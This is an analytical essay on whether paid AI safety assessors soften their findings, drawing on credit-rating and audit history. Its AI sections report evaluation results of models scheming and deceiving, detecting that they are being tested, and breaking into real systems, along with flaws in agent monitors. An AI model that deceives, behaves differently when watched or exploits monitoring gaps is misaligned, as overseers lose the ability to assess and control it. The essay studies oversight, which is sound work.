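Apollo Research normally charges for its work, though neither it nor the labs have published what it was paid for the tests described here. Its harshest known finding appeared in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that an early version of the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even within Anthropic. Anthropic published the advice, said it had largely fixed the underlying problem, and released a later version.

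Apollo's results for GPT-5 that August were milder. OpenAI reported in its system card that the model acted deceptively in about 4% of Apollo's test runs, compared with about 8% for the earlier model o3. It also reported that GPT-5 sometimes detected that it was being tested, which makes the lower figure harder to interpret.

In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo had found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model often said it suspected it was being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little from the results and gave no formal assessment. An assessor that wanted to please Anthropic could easily have presented the same results as good news.

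Irregular, whose payment terms are also undisclosed, tested GPT-5's hacking skills for OpenAI. It found that the model did better than its predecessors but still failed the hardest challenges. OpenAI had little reason to want a different result, since this one showed progress without suggesting that the model was too dangerous to release. So we can learn little from this case about whether Irregular would publish a finding that OpenAI disliked.

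| Assessment | Payment from the lab | Least welcome finding | Withheld from the public | What the lab did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR on Anthropic's research risks, May 2026 | None | Evidence didn't support the conclusion; a survey answer was miscounted | Much of the evidence behind Anthropic's report | Planned to revise the report |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | None | Report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment | Examples suggesting weaker monitoring | Published no known correction |
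| METR on Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | None; free tokens | Progress about twice as fast; public report understated it | Most of the best evidence | Defended the redactions; declared its threshold met |
| AISI on Mythos 5, August and October 2026 | None known; publicly funded | Attacks on real people, with invalid excuses | No redactions known | Published its own investigation |
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Undisclosed | Advice not to release an early version | Most of the detail behind Apollo's summary | Said it had largely fixed the problem; released a later version |
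| Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Undisclosed | Too much test awareness to draw a conclusion | No formal assessment existed | Released the model |
| Irregular on GPT-5, August 2025 | Undisclosed | Better at hacking than earlier models | Unknown | Released the model |

Apollo, the assessor most likely to have been paid, made the bluntest recommendation in the table, which suggests that paid assessors don't always write gentle reports. But Apollo was criticizing an early version, which Anthropic could fix before launch and then present as a success for its testing process. METR mostly criticized Anthropic's reasoning and candor, and that criticism is harder for a company to turn into good publicity.

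Apollo and Irregular tested how models behave, while METR reviewed the arguments Anthropic made about its models. If METR's reports seem harsher on the company, the reason could be METR's independence from fees, its different task, or the quality of the reports it reviewed.

### Why these reports can't settle the question

The table contains only seven assessments. Even if all seven were completely candid, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with softening in as many as 35% of all assessments. The calculation also treats the seven as a random sample, which they are not. They are well-known reports, and a report is more likely to become well known if it contains something striking.

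Labs also choose most of their assessors. If a lab avoids a team because it expects a harsh report, that report is never written, and a team chosen for its milder methods has no need to soften its findings.

METR's record is a poor benchmark for complete independence because METR needs the labs' permission to see the evidence. As Bot Mutiny notes, METR acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. If paid and unpaid reports turned out to be equally critical, that could mean either that fees do no harm or that the need for access softens both equally.

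An assessor may also drop a worrying line of inquiry early, or decide not to ask for a record that the lab would probably refuse. Neither decision leaves evidence that later researchers could compare with the published report. Anthropic's canceled check on computing power is an exception because METR had planned it openly enough to report the cancellation.

Labs sometimes publish unfavorable things about themselves, so an unfavorable sentence in an assessment doesn't prove that the assessor was independent. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers topics from Anthropic's August report, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and training that directly rewarded misaligned behavior. A useful measure of independence would have to compare the assessor's conclusions with the evidence it saw.

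### Independence or publicity

The critical reports do show that an assessor can embarrass a lab and keep working with it. METR faulted Anthropic's evidence in May, and by August METR staff were working inside the company with more access than they had expected. Some criticism has also led to changes. After METR and Redwood Research found flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

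Preparing for outside review can help a lab find problems it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of tests with internet access, and the company found the fourth case while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

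Skeptics think labs can tolerate such criticism because inviting a friendly but respected critic earns them credit for openness without giving anyone the power to stop them. Gyges argued that presenting METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic was so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. Gyges compared METR's staff with accountants, who would normally be considered conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

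The wording of the findings partly supports this argument. METR repeatedly agreed that risk was low while objecting to the evidence. Anthropic can quote the agreement, and busy readers may miss the objection. The reviews also came too late to affect the decisions they were about. METR published its objections to the February report in May, and its views on the July models in October and November, when they could influence only the next report or model.

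METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed may also be an example of what Leicht described, an alarming finding that doubles as advertising. Anthropic had a safety reason to understate the figure and a commercial reason to welcome a higher one. The finding is therefore hard to classify as simply favorable or unfavorable, which may help explain why McCandlish could readily agree with much of METR's report.

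Under the skeptics' argument, however, no report could ever count in a lab's favor, because harsh reports would show that the lab is paying for credibility and mild ones that it is paying for leniency. A fairer test is whether criticism leads the lab to give up something it would have preferred to keep, such as a launch date, a profitable product or a reassuring public claim. By that standard, Anthropic's revisions and OpenAI's patches count slightly in the labs' favor, but none of the assessments in the table is known to have kept a finished model off the market.

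### A study that could measure softening

To measure the effect of payment, researchers could give two teams the same model and the same question. The lab would pay one team and might hire it again, while a charity or government would pay the other team the same fee. Both teams need to be paid because a paid team could spend more hours than volunteers and might find more problems for that reason alone. The teams would also need equal access now and the same promise of access later, and researchers should assign the payers at random.

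It would help if the researchers knew about one flaw in advance. The lab could plant it, for example by leaving a gap in a monitor that lets an AI agent copy one type of file, and tell only the researchers. Each assessment team would store its test records and every draft with a third party as it worked. If a team never found the flaw, it lacked skill, time or luck. If a team recorded the flaw but left it out of its report or described it there as minor, it had softened the finding.

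Two panels of judges, neither told who had paid the assessors, would score each assessment from 0 to 10. The first panel would read only the test records and rate how serious the problems were. The second would rate how serious the report made them sound, after an editor had removed names and any hints about funding. The difference between the scores would measure how much the team had softened its findings, so a team whose records scored 8 and whose report scored 5 would have softened them by 3 points. The researchers would then compare the average difference for lab-paid teams with that for the other teams.

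Such a study might not need to be very large. Suppose the difference in softening between two teams testing the same model has a standard deviation of 2 points. If lab payment softened reports by 2 points on average, about 10 pairs of assessments would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an average effect of 1 point would take about 34 pairs, or 68 assessments.

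The design has two main weaknesses. Assessors who know they are in a study may be unusually careful, which would hide some of the softening that happens in ordinary work. Both teams also get the same question, so the study can't measure softening by narrowing the scope, which may be the most common kind. Researchers could study scope by letting some teams negotiate their questions with the lab and recording every request they drafted, including those they never sent.

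At least one lab would have to take part, and a lab that expected an embarrassing result might refuse. A cheaper version would avoid this problem by using test records from a model that anyone can download. Researchers would send the same records to many assessors and ask each to write a public conclusion. A company with a stake in the model and a real prospect of more work to offer would pay half of the assessors, and an independent fund would pay the other half. This would show whether people read the same evidence more kindly when the party being judged is paying, though it wouldn't capture the pressure that comes from needing access.

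## Credit rating agencies before and after 2008

AI assessment still lacks a controlled study of how payment affects assessors, but the history of credit ratings comes close to one. In the 1970s, one of the two big American rating agencies changed who paid it, while its rival kept its existing arrangement and rated the same bonds. Researchers have since compared the ratings of large and small clients, studied what happened when new competitors entered the market, and checked the results against default records.

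A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses a scale whose steps are called notches. AAA is the safest grade, BBB- is the lowest that counts as investment grade, and investors call anything below that junk. Ratings let investors judge tens of thousands of securities on one familiar scale (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Regulators rely on them too. Many pension and money market funds can buy only investment-grade debt, and insurers must hold more capital against lower-rated investments. A higher rating therefore reduces a borrower's interest costs and lets more institutions buy its debt, even if the rating is wrong.

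### From investors' fees to issuers' fees

Before the crash of 1929, rating agencies sold subscriptions to investors. After it, their business stagnated for decades, partly because they had failed to foresee the fall in bond prices, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974.

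The economist Lawrence White has suggested several reasons why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made lenders nervous, so companies had more reason to pay for proof that they were sound. Regulators had also required many investors to rely on ratings, so issuers needed a rating to sell their bonds widely.

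For about two decades the agencies earned most of their money from many companies, none of which provided much of it alone. Mortgage securities changed this. A bank pooled thousands of home loans and divided the right to the borrowers' payments into slices called tranches. The top tranche was paid first, and the bottom one absorbed the first losses. Banks then pooled tranches from many deals and sliced them again to make collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The agency decided how much of each deal could carry an AAA rating. That decision was worth a lot to the bank, because investors accepted lower interest on the AAA part.

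The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported that Moody's revenue from structured products of this kind rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's revenue. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, note that this market was much more concentrated than the one for corporate bonds, and that a few issuers repeatedly used the same agencies. An agency that annoyed one of these issuers could lose a long series of deals.

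### Inside Moody's and S&P

In July 2007, Moody's and S&P began mass downgrades that eventually lowered most of the mortgage securities they had rated AAA to junk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the original ratings on the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models, and too few staff and other resources. Legal rules that steered banks, insurers and pension funds toward highly rated assets increased demand for generous ratings. Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*, a news report on the inquiry, describes analysts who faced the threat of being fired if they lost lucrative business.

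In a 2004 memorandum, S&P recognized a formal role in "criteria discussion" (the discussion of rating methods) for its Client Value Managers, the sales staff who managed commercial relationships with issuers. Efing and Hau quote the memorandum, which the US Justice Department later used in its lawsuit against the company.

Former Moody's employees gave the Commission similar accounts. Eric Kolchinsky, who for most of 2007 ran the business that rated subprime CDOs, testified that managers had to justify even a drop of a few percentage points in market share (Kolchinsky, 2010, *Statement and Testimony by Eric Kolchinsky Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). Richard Michalek, who had analyzed the legal documents of complex deals, said that the threat of losing business to a competitor undermined Moody's independence even if no bank carried it out (Michalek, 2010, *Statement of Richard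 Michalek*). Moody's had eliminated Michalek's position in 2007, which may have biased the testimony, but the two accounts support each other and the Senate's documents.

The agencies denied that any of this had affected their ratings. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, wrote that this seemed correct at the time, since the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing emails among more than two million that the SEC had examined. Emails can show that analysts were under pressure, but researchers had to study the ratings themselves to find out whether the pressure changed them.

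### How honest raters can still produce inflated ratings

Economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest, because issuers can shop for ratings. Honest agencies make mistakes in both directions, but an issuer that can choose among their ratings will publish one that is too high and discard one that is too low.

Suppose a bond has a true 5% chance of default. Two agencies each estimate the chance as either 3% or 7%, with equal probability and independently of each other, so each is right on average. The issuer consults both and publishes the lower estimate. Investors see 7% only if both agencies estimate 7%, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise they see 3%. The average published estimate is (0.25 × 7%) + (0.75 × 3%) = 4%, one percentage point too low.

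The error grows if the issuer consults more agencies or if the bond is harder to judge:

| Agencies consulted | Average published estimate if each agency is off by 2 points | If each is off by 4 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 4% | 3% |
| Three | 3.5% | 2% |

The last column illustrates Skreta and Veldkamp's point about complexity. The agencies are as honest as before, but they disagree more, so the issuer gains more by choosing among them. Shopping also makes small errors more likely to produce undeserved grades. If the top grade required an estimate below 4%, this bond would get it half the time from one agency and three quarters of the time after shopping between two.

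An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted two agencies could correct the average error by adding back a percentage point. The theory therefore works only if some investors don't know about the discarded opinions or don't allow for them. Shopping must also be cheap. It was, because an agency usually received its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes got a smaller sum for work on a deal that went elsewhere. Griffin and Tang add that the banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating.

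An agency that expects issuers to shop for ratings may lower its standards to win the business, which economists call catering. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, looked for both behaviors in CDOs. They found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single AAA rating. If issuers had only been shopping, the double-rated tranches should have been safer, because neither agency had turned them down. Agencies also adjusted their own models' results upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. Both findings suggest that the agencies were catering to issuers, not just making honest mistakes that issuers exploited.

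### Why reputation protects least in a boom

The agencies' main defense was that nobody would pay for ratings that investors had stopped believing. Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet tested this reasoning in a 2009 model and found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. The agency would lose that other income after a scandal, so it works like the collateral bond in DeAngelo's theory of auditing. When complex products supply most of its income, the agency has too little other income to lose, and it may rate accurately until investors trust it highly and then inflate its ratings.

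Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro published a related model in 2012 that explains why agencies are more likely to inflate ratings during a boom. There are more deals to rate, few borrowers default and many investors take ratings on trust, so an inflated rating earns the agency more and is less likely to damage its reputation soon. The model also gives a reason to be wary of competition between agencies, because a second agency lets the issuer shop around for a better rating.

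### What changed when S&P's clients began to pay

S&P's switch from charging investors to charging bond issuers in July 1974 is probably the cleanest test of whether ratings depend on who pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout. While S&P still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

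S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category. This lowered the yield on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The rise was limited to bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had become more lenient for an unrelated reason, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

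A higher rating may also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the switches at both agencies and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. Companies that an issuer-paid agency rated more optimistically also tended to be more profitable later. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better private information. Some of the rise that Jiang and colleagues measured may therefore have reflected good news that S&P had previously missed.

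The two results are compatible. A company that pays a rating agency can give it both more information and more reason to rate the company favorably, and the effect on accuracy depends on which matters more. The same is true when an AI lab chooses its own assessor and gives it internal records that no other outsider can see.

### Better ratings for better clients

Efing and Hau tested whether agencies favored the banks that gave them the most work. They studied 672 mortgage- and asset-backed deals, most of them European, rated by Moody's, S&P and Fitch. For each bank and agency, they measured how much securitization business the two did together in a year. They then compared the agency's ratings of that bank's deals with the ratings expected from the deals' risk, accounting for late payments on the loans, protection against losses and lasting differences between banks.

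Efing and Hau put each deal on one scale by converting its tranches' ratings into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for them. When shared business was one standard deviation higher, the extra interest implied by the deal's ratings was lower by 41% of the sample average. The favors were larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004–2006, much as the theories predict. This is the closest measurement of the customer concentration that worries critics of AI assessment, but it compares clients only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the less important banks got accurate ratings.

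A 2012 study by Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similarly rated ones from small issuers, at least during the boom. The large issuers' securities later fell further in price. Investors apparently suspected that the ratings on these securities were generous, but not strongly enough to avoid the losses.

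The agencies have argued that the problem was confined to complex securities. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, tested this on ordinary company loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's credit rating falls. Under a 2005 credit line for Walt Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, while one from A to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 more a year. An agency that judged only Disney's finances would have ignored this difference.

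Herpfer and Maturana followed 1,988 loans, made to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016, whose interest rates depended on the borrower's credit rating. When a downgrade would have cost the company one standard deviation more, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, about a quarter less than the usual 2.6%. The effect was stronger for clients likely to be more profitable to the agency, and where that agency's rating determined the interest rate. It also appeared after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies' troubles would have been hard to hide. They found no such pattern for similar loans whose interest rates depended on accounting ratios instead.

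The paper also has evidence on who pays for inflated ratings. Banks that made these loans charged more when a downgrade would be costly, as if they knew the agency might be slow to act. Investors who later bought the loans did not demand the same compensation. The banks were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them sooner. The least informed readers of a rating therefore seem to have borne most of the cost.

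Other business with a client has a similar effect. Since 2010, Indian regulators have required agencies to disclose whether they sell other services to the companies they rate. Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker studied these disclosures and found that agencies selling a company other services rated its debt about 0.3 notches higher than other agencies rated the same debt, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. Pressure from an agency's owners may also matter. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, found that Moody's ratings became more favorable to issuers, relative to S&P's, after Moody's listed on the stock market in 2000. The paper found little evidence that Moody's higher ratings were more informative.

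### New competitors

Regulators long hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch's share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings changed more in those industries.

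As Fitch's market share grew, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, became less closely related to the yields investors demanded, and predicted default less well. In one comparison, where Fitch's share was low, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting.

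Bae, Kang and Wang challenged this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that would have received higher ratings anyway. Their objection applies more to rating levels than to the worse prediction of default, but the harm from Fitch's growth is now much less certain than it appears from Becker and Milbourn's numbers.

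Competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency that sold its ratings to investors, seems to have had the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes became more informative. Egan-Jones didn't choose its companies at random, so greater investor interest in a company might have improved both agencies' work. The result is still plausible, because Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion that could expose a lenient S&P rating, whereas Fitch gave issuers another agency to hire.

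The evidence is mixed on whether investor-paid agencies are better in general. Efing and Hau cite a comparison in which a subscriber-paid agency was more accurate and timely than Moody's. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones was less strict and less accurate than S&P, but stricter than Fitch and at least as accurate. Since issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, an agency's skill and standards can evidently matter more than who pays it.

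Investors who pay for ratings also have interests of their own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings shifted to suit their investor clients' positions, unless the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice. Investors who don't subscribe can also benefit from ratings that others pay for. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, gives this free-riding as one reason investor-paid agencies can't take over the market.

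### Were the models to blame?

Much of the error in 2008 may have had little to do with fees. Sharma told Congress that virtually nobody had anticipated the collapse. The agencies' models depended on guesses about house prices and about how many borrowers would default at the same time, and there had been no recent nationwide fall in prices to test those guesses against. Careless or fraudulent lending also made the loans look safer than they were. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* describes two Moody's models, one for mortgage securities and another for the CDOs made from them. If the first was too optimistic, the second started from ratings that were already wrong. Because most CDOs had similar structures, one mistake could make hundreds of ratings wrong.

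Griffin and Tang separated a major rating agency's model from its judgment. They used the agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including how large an AAA tranche the model allowed. They built a simple simulation, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's, so the model was fairly standard. But the correlation between the AAA share the model allowed and the share the agency approved was only 0.49.

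The agency's adjustments were upward in 84% of cases. On average, they added AAA ratings to a further 12.1% of the CDO. The agency added the most to the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share according to the model, raising that share from 42.6% to 69.4%. It added almost nothing to the fifth with the largest share.

Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments were not explained by good reasons analysts might have had to overrule a crude model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, the opposite of what good judgment would produce. The agency had also relaxed its formal standard. Of the AAA CDOs completed before April 2007, only 1.4% met its published limit on default risk for that grade, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA.

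Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and worth about 20% less, a difference of $86 billion across the sample. However, BBB is still investment grade, and most AAA mortgage securities ended up as junk, so the model was badly wrong even before anyone adjusted its results.

The two explanations also overlap, because an agency that profits from a generous model has less reason to look for its faults or hire people who might find them. Nobody has worked out how much of the damage each explains. Bad models probably explain much of the collapse in mortgage ratings. Fees probably made those ratings worse, and also caused a smaller, more persistent bias in ratings of ordinary corporate debt, where the agencies had decades of experience.

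### What reform changed

The reforms that followed still let issuers choose and pay the agencies. Congress asked the SEC to study a stronger remedy, the Franken amendment, which would have had an independent board assign agencies to deals, but the SEC never adopted it.

The SEC's main rule on conflicts of interest is Rule 17g-5, which it first adopted in 2007 and later expanded. An agency may not rate a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous year, or rate a deal after advising the issuer how to design it. Its analysts may not negotiate fees, and since 2014 its sales staff may not take part in ratings. A bank that hires an agency to rate a structured product must put the information it gives the agency on a protected website, where rival agencies can use it to issue unsolicited ratings. The SEC hoped this would expose lenient ratings, but rivals have made little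 use of it, probably because no one pays them for the work.

The 10% limit would be hard to apply to AI assessors. An assessor that earned its revenue equally from the six signatories of the White House accord would get about 17% from each, so it would have to turn all of them away.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added yearly SEC inspections of rating agencies and required the agencies to review past ratings when an analyst leaves to work for a company they had rated. It also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, so that fewer institutions would have to buy securities with a particular grade. The SEC can check whether an agency followed its own procedures, but it still can't regulate the substance of a rating or the method behind it.

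S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, to settle prosecutors' claims over their ratings before the crisis. Both again promised high-quality ratings, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became more willing to impose costly downgrades after the settlements. Their bias against such downgrades stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016.

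Issuer-pays remains the dominant arrangement, and the newest worry is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies. Many of these loans have private ratings, which only the borrower and its lenders can see. An industry comment that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends," quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, fits this market well. Insurers use private ratings to determine how much capital they must hold, so the investor, who was supposed to want a strict rating, benefits from a high one, as the borrower does.

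Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates US state insurance regulators, compared a sample of private ratings with their own assessments and found the private ratings more than two notches higher on average. Rating firms disputed the comparison, and the staff's methods may have been too harsh on small borrowers. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that smaller agencies had commercial reasons to inflate ratings of insurers' private assets. Since January 2026, the association's staff have been able to challenge a rating that seems at least three notches too high. Unlike the SEC's inspections, this after-the-fact check addresses whether the rating is right.

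Egan-Jones, whose investor-paid ratings had apparently made S&P more careful, is now one of the busiest agencies in private ratings. Once it had large paying clients of its own, it faced the usual conflicts of interest. In 2022 the SEC penalized it for rating a client that exceeded the 10% limit and for letting its chief executive take part in both selling and deciding a rating.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

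AI assessment resembles the market for mortgage securities more than the market for corporate bonds. A few labs buy most of the assessments and return with each new model, as the banks did with each new deal. The methods are new and leave assessors as much room for judgment as the CDO analysts had when they overruled their model. Labs can also learn an assessor's methods in advance. Research found that rating agencies favored their best clients most on complicated deals, so AI assessors may be prone to the same bias.

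Regulators required many investors to use credit ratings, whereas few people have to use an AI assessment. A bank could profit from an AAA rating that investors doubted, because the rating still let pension funds buy the security. A lab gains much less from a safety report that nobody believes. Reputation should therefore protect AI assessments better than it protected ratings, as long as assessments remain voluntary. If a law or a large customer began to require a favorable report without checking its quality, labs would benefit from having one even if it convinced nobody. The accord's promise to hire an auditor moves slightly toward such a requirement.

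The other big difference is that AI assessments are harder to check against outcomes, which makes them harder to trust. Borrowers default often enough for researchers to find out which ratings were too high, although even that took years. No comparable list exists of AI models that turned out to be dangerous after an assessor had called them safe.

Researchers studying AI assessment also lack the kind of comparison that the 1974 study relied on. Jiang and colleagues could detect a shift of a fifth of a rating category because two agencies had graded hundreds of the same bonds on nearly identical scales. AI assessors seldom answer the same question about the same model, and they report their conclusions in prose. As a result, nobody could currently measure a bias in their reports, even if it were as large as the one at S&P.

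## Company auditors and the clients who pay them

Companies pay their auditors, just as bond issuers pay rating agencies, but the law regulates auditors much more tightly. A listed company in the United States or the EU must have an outside accounting firm examine its yearly accounts. The firm tests a sample of transactions, asks banks and customers to confirm what the company reports about them, and questions managers about their estimates. It then publishes an opinion, which is usually "clean," meaning the accounts give a fair picture. Since 2002, US law has required an audit committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, to appoint the auditor and set the fee the company pays.

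Auditing is therefore a good test of whether rules can make issuer-pays work. Thousands of companies receive comparable audit reports every year, and since 2001 American companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors. Researchers can use these records to check whether auditors are more lenient with the clients who pay them most.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy company and then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships outside its accounts. Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, had approved those accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, with about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

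Some of Andersen's consulting concerned transactions it also had to audit. The firm billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on two groups of partnerships, LJM and Chewco, so an auditor who objected to them would have been criticizing colleagues' work. Enron called the combination of auditing and consulting an "integrated audit," and most of its directors considered it an advantage.

Andersen had doubts about Enron long before the collapse, and in February 2001 its senior staff discussed whether to keep the client. CNN/Money's *Andersen's 'wake-up call'* (2002) describes an internal email about the meeting. The email mentioned the amounts kept off Enron's books and the conflict of interest of Enron's finance chief, who also managed LJM. Andersen kept the client, and a main consideration was that its fees could reach $100 million. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass,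 a senior partner who had been critical, from overseeing the work. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that fees had made the firm less vigilant.

Enron's audit committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but Robert Jaedicke, its chairman for more than ten years, rarely spoke to the auditors outside official meetings. Jaedicke told a senator that no auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, and that "they would not last very long if they did that."

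Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument the firm had far more to lose if its other clients left than to gain from pleasing Enron. Clients did leave in early 2002, after Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice that June, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. The risk of losing its other clients hadn't been enough to make Andersen drop Enron or confront it. Perhaps the partners involved thought exposure was unlikely, or perhaps Enron mattered much more to their careers than to the firm.

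### Wirecard and EY

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted consulting, strengthened audit committees and created a public board to inspect auditors. The EU later adopted rules that were stricter in some respects. But in June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) notes that EY, one of the Big Four firms, had given Wirecard clean audits for more than a decade.

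The missing cash should have been easy to check. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that EY had gone more than three years without directly asking a Singapore bank to confirm the money Wirecard claimed to hold there. Wirecard's board also had no audit committee until 2019.

No one has shown that EY went easy on Wirecard to keep its fees. Germany's audit watchdog, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018, but did not formally decide whether it had acted intentionally or negligently. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that APAS fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of "public interest" companies, though it could still renew existing contracts. Losing clients such as Commerzbank probably hurt EY more than the fine.

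Investors are still trying to recover money from EY. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court upheld a ruling that had set back thousands of shareholders seeking compensation, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). The court held that investors could not pursue their claims against EY through a single model case, but *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that their lawyers plan to resume the individual lawsuits. When Wirecard collapsed, German law also capped a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million. Parliament raised the cap the following year.

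### Do important clients get lenient audits?

Researchers can't tell from famous failures whether auditors usually favor the clients they most need, so they look at how often auditors give struggling companies a going-concern report, which warns that the company may not survive. They also look at accruals, the adjustments that turn a company's cash flow into its reported profit, such as a deduction for bills that customers aren't expected to pay. Lenient auditors let managers use accruals to make profits look better or smoother.

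Reynolds and Francis used both measures on the 1996 accounts of companies audited by 499 local offices of the largest firms. Auditors gave going-concern reports to 9.2% of the 2,439 companies that were losing money or cash. They were slightly more likely to give one to a client that mattered more to the office. If a client's share of the office's business rose by ten percentage points, a 9.2% chance would rise to about 10.2%. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the result for accruals was clearer. More important clients had smaller accruals, and these varied about a third less from company to company, which suggests that auditors gave their managers less freedom.

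However, the study's measure of client importance is weaker than it looks, because it uses the logarithm of each client's sales, which shrinks the differences between clients. In an office with two clients, one selling $1 billion a year and the other $10 million, the larger would count as only 60% of the office's business. Audit fees do rise more slowly than sales, but not as slowly as the logarithm implies. The measure mostly reflects how many clients an office has, so the result is better evidence about small offices than about offices with one dominant client.

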